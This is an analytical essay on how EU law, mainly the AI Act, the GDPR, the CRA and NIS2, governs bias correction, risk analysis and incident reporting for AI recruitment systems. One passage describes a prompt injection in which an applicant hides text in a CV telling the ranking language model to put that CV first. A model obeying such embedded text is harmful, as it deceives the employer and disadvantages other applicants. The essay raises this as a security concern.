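The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that harmful biases can also result from what deployers do, or arise in systems outside the high-risk tier. The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text includes those words. The preamble also says that bias detection and correction "constitute a substantial public interest". Ruohonen had wondered how regulators and courts would interpret this point. The legislators have now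 made their position clear, although a court could still find a particular provider's data collection disproportionate.

None of the eight verdicts changes for the software company in Ruohonen's scenarios. Marketing, sharing and unnecessary collection remain violations, and consent is as doubtful as before. But an employer can now obtain the favourable verdict in the ethnicity scenario, and can lawfully test whether the program it uses relies on proxies.

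The employer may have more freedom than the provider. Article 4a still limits the provider of a high-risk system to checking its datasets for bias, while the paragraph on deployers refers to biases in general. Read literally, that paragraph would let an employer compare the program's actual recommendations across ethnic groups. But condition (d) would stop the employer from passing the underlying data to the software company, which is usually the only party that can repair the program. The employer could probably still share anonymous summary figures.

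Processing data to correct bias also requires a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Deployers have no obligation to look for bias under Article 4a of the AI Act, so an employer can hardly cite the Act as its legal obligation. The same is probably true of the provider until its own duty to check for bias begins in December 2027. Both might have to rely on their legitimate interests instead. People can object to processing on that basis, and van Bekkum warned that too many objections could make the data unrepresentative. No legal basis obliges applicants to state their ethnicity.

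### Recruitment systems built on language models

The engineers in Ruohonen's analysis control their training data and can add to them. Many developers, however, now build on another company's model and never see its training data. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examine such a case in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, where a recruitment system uses another company's language model without further training. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numerical representations, scores the match and produces a shortlist. A human recruiter makes the final decision.

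The two papers also differ in method. Ruohonen worked alone and used the legal texts to judge hypothetical cases. Punzi and colleagues worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its documentation requirements into a toolkit of questions for providers. The toolkit covers much more of the Act than Ruohonen's paper, but it does not tell a provider whether a given plan is lawful, which Ruohonen tries to do. Punzi and colleagues illustrate the toolkit with a simplified example and leave empirical evaluation to future work, and neither paper shows that its method makes a recruitment system less discriminatory.

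Their central finding is that the recruitment company is responsible for the finished system's compliance, but the model's supplier may hold the evidence the company needs. This weakens Ruohonen's account of bias correction. If the language model associates certain names with weaker candidates, the recruitment company cannot fix this by adding applicants to a training set it does not have. It can test the system's results, remove names before the model reads the CVs, change its instructions to the model, or choose another supplier.

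Since the 2026 amendment, the supplier can use sensitive data to look for such biases, because Article 4a also covers model providers. It has no duty under that article to do so, and it could not pass the data on to the recruitment company. The company would have to rely on what the supplier told it about the tests, or repeat them with its own sensitive data.

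## Risk concepts and overlapping duties in EU law, 2024–2026

A recruitment company also has to protect the CVs it collects and the program that ranks them. Cyber security law governs much of this work, and most of Ruohonen's legal papers since 2024 are about that law. They mention AI only in passing, but they examine what "risk" means in EU laws and what happens when several laws impose similar duties on the same software. Both questions matter for the AI Act. No known paper of his deals with general-purpose models.

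### Five laws and six questions

In their August 2025 paper on risk, Ruohonen and colleagues compare five laws that they regard as the core of EU cyber security legislation, and the AI Act is not among them.

- The Cybersecurity Act (2019) sets up European schemes for certifying the security of products.
- The GDPR includes duties to keep personal data secure.
- The CRA covers products that connect to a network.
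- The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive of 2022 protects essential services against dangers ranging from natural disasters to terrorism.
- The NIS2 Directive, also from 2022, covers the cyber security of organisations in critical sectors such as energy and health.

They read selected provisions of each law, leave out case law, and sort the laws by six questions. One question is whether the law's idea of risk starts from likely attackers, the "assets" it protects, or technical weaknesses in a system. They admit that "asset" is an awkward word for the people the GDPR protects. Another question is whether the law accepts residual risk, the risk that remains after countermeasures. The table summarizes their answers. The last column, which is not theirs, applies the same questions to the AI Act as an illustration.

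| Question | Cybersecurity Act | GDPR | CRA | CER | NIS2 | AI Act (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Attackers, systems | Assets, systems | Assets, systems | Assets | Assets, systems | Assets, systems |
| Only man-made risks? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk as probability and impact? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts residual risk? | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
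| Kind of security | Technical | Technical, organisational | Technical, organisational | Organisational, human, national | Technical, organisational, human | Technical, organisational |
| Stage | Development | Development, operation | Development, operation | Operation | Development, operation | Development, operation |

The five laws converge most clearly on the conventional formula:

risk = probability of a threat × impact of the threat

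Companies rarely have reliable figures for a risk's probability or impact, so they usually place each risk in a grid with rows for probability and columns for impact.

The laws protect different things, so the same data theft can be serious under one and minor under another. If a thief copies applicants' CVs, a GDPR analysis covers the harm to the applicants, a CRA analysis covers the product and its users, and a NIS2 analysis covers whether a hospital or power company can keep running.

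Two of the classifications are debatable. Ruohonen and colleagues list NIS2 as covering only man-made risks, but the directive's preamble also mentions fire and flood. They find no acceptance of residual risk in the GDPR. The regulation doesn't use the term, but it does tolerate some risk, since a company need not report a data breach that is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

Their remarks on the AI Act are brief. Citing Hanif and colleagues, they note that practitioners have struggled to understand what "significant harms", and even fundamental rights, mean in the Act. This matters because the Act bans manipulative AI only where it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

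The Cybersecurity Act sets its certification levels by the probability and impact of an incident, but leaves unclear what the incident might damage. Ruohonen and colleagues also conclude that nobody can work out the impact from the text, and add that Almada and Petit had raised a similar point about the AI Act. Both remarks rely on other people's research, so they are not independent evidence about the AI Act.

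### The AI Act's definition of risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. This closely resembles the formula in the five cyber security laws, with "harm" in place of "threat".

That substitution changes the analysis because a cyber threat normally involves an attacker, whereas a ranking program can harm applicants even when everyone involved means well. The question about kinds of security therefore fits the AI Act badly. For example, a recruiter who checks the program's rankings is correcting its mistakes, which is hardly a security measure. Attackers matter mainly under Article 15, which requires protection against threats such as manipulated training data.

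The clearest difference is over residual risk. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks and then judge whether the remaining ones are acceptable. It sets no threshold, so the concept is not easy to apply even though it is written into the law. Ruohonen and colleagues want more research on acceptable and residual risk in cyber security law.

Ruohonen and colleagues also examine adjectives and other words that tighten or relax a duty. In the GDPR, "state of the art" tightens the duty to secure data, while "the cost of implementation" relaxes it. Article 8 of the AI Act refers to the state of the art but not to cost, so it would look stricter by this method. But they warn against drawing firm conclusions from single words, and the Act contains many flexible terms. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on technical standards for robust AI, finds the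 broad wording of Article 15 consistent with a law for all kinds of AI, but says that detailed standards are needed to complement it.

The term "systemic risk" can have different meanings in EU law. Under the CRA, the EU's cyber security agency ENISA assesses whether certain dangers pose such a risk to the whole internal market, but the law doesn't define the term. Ruohonen and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses it in a very different context. The AI Act gives it another meaning, tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

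They advise looking for overlaps and, where possible, carrying out one risk analysis for several laws. Article 9 of the AI Act lets providers combine its risk management with procedures that other EU laws require. A combined analysis would still have to rate each danger separately for each law. For example, a bias against older applicants may be the most serious risk under the AI Act but not appear at all under the CRA.

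Such an analysis also requires knowing the setting in which people will use the product. Companies selling one product to many customers often lack this knowledge, Ruohonen and colleagues observe. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants can test it on typical job applications, but a hospital and a shipyard attract different applicants. Ruohonen and colleagues suggest research on reusable scenarios and templates.

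### What the CRA adds to the GDPR

Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang (2025) studied overlap in more detail in *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR*. They asked what the developers of a product that already complies with the GDPR would still have to do under the CRA. To answer this, they looked for the requirements that the two laws share, and then for the CRA requirements outside that overlap. They considered only products that process personal data, and only the CRA's essential requirements.

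The two laws overlap on data minimisation, traceability, data erasure, security testing and the classic trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The CRA has seven further groups of requirements:

1. Sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities.
2. Ship them with secure default settings.
3. Provide security updates, typically for at least five years.
4. Keep the attack surface small, meaning the number of places where an attacker could get in.
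5. Use techniques that limit the damage from a successful attack.
6. Keep a software bill of materials, which is a list of the product's components.
7. Improve the handling of vulnerabilities, with a published policy for people who want to report one.

One measure does not always satisfy both laws, even where their duties overlap. The CRA's integrity requirement also covers commands, programs and configuration, and its data minimisation rule extends to non-personal data. Overlapping duties can also conflict. Ruohonen and colleagues say that developers have to balance traceability, which usually means logging, against data minimisation. Article 12 of the AI Act adds to this tension by requiring automatic logging in every high-risk system. A log of why a program rejected someone helps with investigating bias, but it also adds to the personal data that must be protected.

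The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities raises the question of who has to know about them. Ruohonen and colleagues think that checking the major vulnerability databases would be enough for now. That check works less well for a program that uses a language model to rank applicants. An applicant can hide text in a CV that tells the model to rank that CV first. Developers know about this weakness, but it may have no database entry and no complete fix.

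The CRA also links directly to the AI Act. According to Nannini and colleagues, compliance with the CRA can count towards the cyber security part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but the provider still has to show that the program is accurate and robust. The risk paper deliberately leaves out the CRA article that creates this link.

The mapping paper lists cloud services among the CRA's exclusions, so a ranking program that employers use only as a website would probably fall outside it. The same program would be covered if it were installed on an employer's own server.

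### One incident, several reports

Suppose that in early 2028 a large hospital recruits nurses with a ranking program installed on its own server. An attacker exploits a flaw in the program, copies thousands of CVs, and changes the program's settings to mark down applicants with foreign names. The hospital and the software company might have to report under four laws. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes the staged deadlines of NIS2 and the CRA, and Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate ones.

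| Law | Who reports | What triggers the report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | Software company | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | National response team and ENISA |
| NIS2 | Hospital | A significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report generally within a month | National response team or authority |
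| GDPR | Hospital | A breach of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the applicants if the risk is high |
| AI Act | Software company, after the hospital informs it | A serious incident involving the AI system | At most 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | Market surveillance authority |

The CRA's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to Traficom, the authority that receives the reports in Finland. In *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) had identified the compulsory reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities as one of the law's new demands.

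These duties are poorly synchronised. The software company must send its CRA warning within a day of learning about the attack, perhaps before anyone has noticed the altered rankings. Its AI Act report is due once it has established a link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the program and a serious incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU laws meant to protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against the nurses would fit this definition, but it is less clear whether the theft of their CVs would count by itself.

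If biased training data had caused the same discrimination, with no attacker and no theft, the company would normally have to file only the AI Act report, and the first deadline would move from 24 hours to as much as 15 days. The period is longer because finding out whether a program discriminates takes more work than confirming a break-in. However, the program could go on rejecting applicants while the company investigates.

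The AI Act is designed to avoid some duplication. If providers of Annex III systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The company in the example would still have to report the discrimination, because it is such a breach.

The list would change again with a different employer or cause. Nannini and colleagues describe an incident with an AI agent that could require reports under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. If the fault lay in a language model with systemic risk, the model's provider would also have to report a serious incident to the AI Office. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that reports under the AI Act go to different bodies and that nobody has a mandate to bring them together. An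 authority that sees one hospital's case might therefore miss a pattern across many hospitals.

Nannini and colleagues also discuss a proposed single entry point for incident reports. It could save companies from submitting the same facts several times, but it would not by itself align the deadlines or the definitions of a reportable incident. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes a tamper-evident record of what AI agents and their human supervisors did. A company could use one such record for all its reports, much as Ruohonen and colleagues suggest sharing one risk analysis. The company would still have to work out which incidents to report and to whom.

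Ruohonen's work on cyber security gives some reason to doubt that authorities will handle the reports evenly. In *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database*, Ruohonen (2026) studied a database that the EU created under NIS2. Spain's authority had been particularly active in it, and those in Finland, Poland and Slovakia had also taken part. The other European authorities had not yet done so. The study predates compulsory reporting under the CRA and does not cover AI incidents, but the unevenness resembles what he found in product-safety alerts in 2021.

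The EU has a separate layer of crisis management for the largest incidents. Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti (2025), in *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management*, found that EU law equates a cyber security crisis with a large-scale incident, such as one that a single member state cannot handle. An attack through a component that thousands of employers use might qualify, but an incident confined to one hospital's ranking program would not.

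### Whether the Act is truly risk-based

Some legal scholars object that the AI Act is not truly risk-based because politicians drew up its risk categories with little evidence. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and acknowledged that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the Council then added more uses to the categories, with little explanation of why they chose them. The scholars support the principle that greater risks should bring stricter rules, and believe that guidelines and standards could still move the Act closer to it.

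The fixed categories can produce odd results. A program that profiles job applicants is high-risk even if the employer hires two people a year, while a dating app with millions of users is not, although the Dutch case of Breeze shows that such an app can discriminate too. The advantage of a closed list is that a company can usually tell in advance whether its product is on it.

The critics also say that the Act ignores benefits. In medicine, for example, an opaque system may be more accurate than one whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify some risks by the device's benefits, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows this. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because Article 7 requires the Commission to consider a system's benefits when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. The criticism is stronger for a provider assessing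 a single product, because the risk management rules contain no comparable requirement.

Ruohonen generally takes a law's categories as given and tries to establish what developers must do. In his papers, he does not test the Act's categories against evidence of harm or examine whether its rules weigh benefits properly. But he shares the critics' concern about vague terms, and his 2021 doubts about mixing ethics with product safety are close to their view that risk management is a poor way to protect fundamental rights.

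The 2025 risk paper takes a different position on that last point. The critics argue that a violation of rights is not a matter of degree, because an act is either lawful or unlawful, and that an average across society can hide a serious wrong to one person. Ruohonen and colleagues, discussing the GDPR, question the supposed choice between a rights-based and a risk-based law. They think the two belong together because the risks to assess are risks to people's rights.

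Their view works well for deciding what to test but less well for deciding which risks to accept. The provider of a ranking program cannot examine every possible bias, so it makes sense to start with the most likely and most harmful ones. The provider can also reasonably accept a small chance that its tests have missed some discrimination, but it cannot treat unlawful discrimination that the tests have found as an acceptable residual risk, however few applicants are affected.
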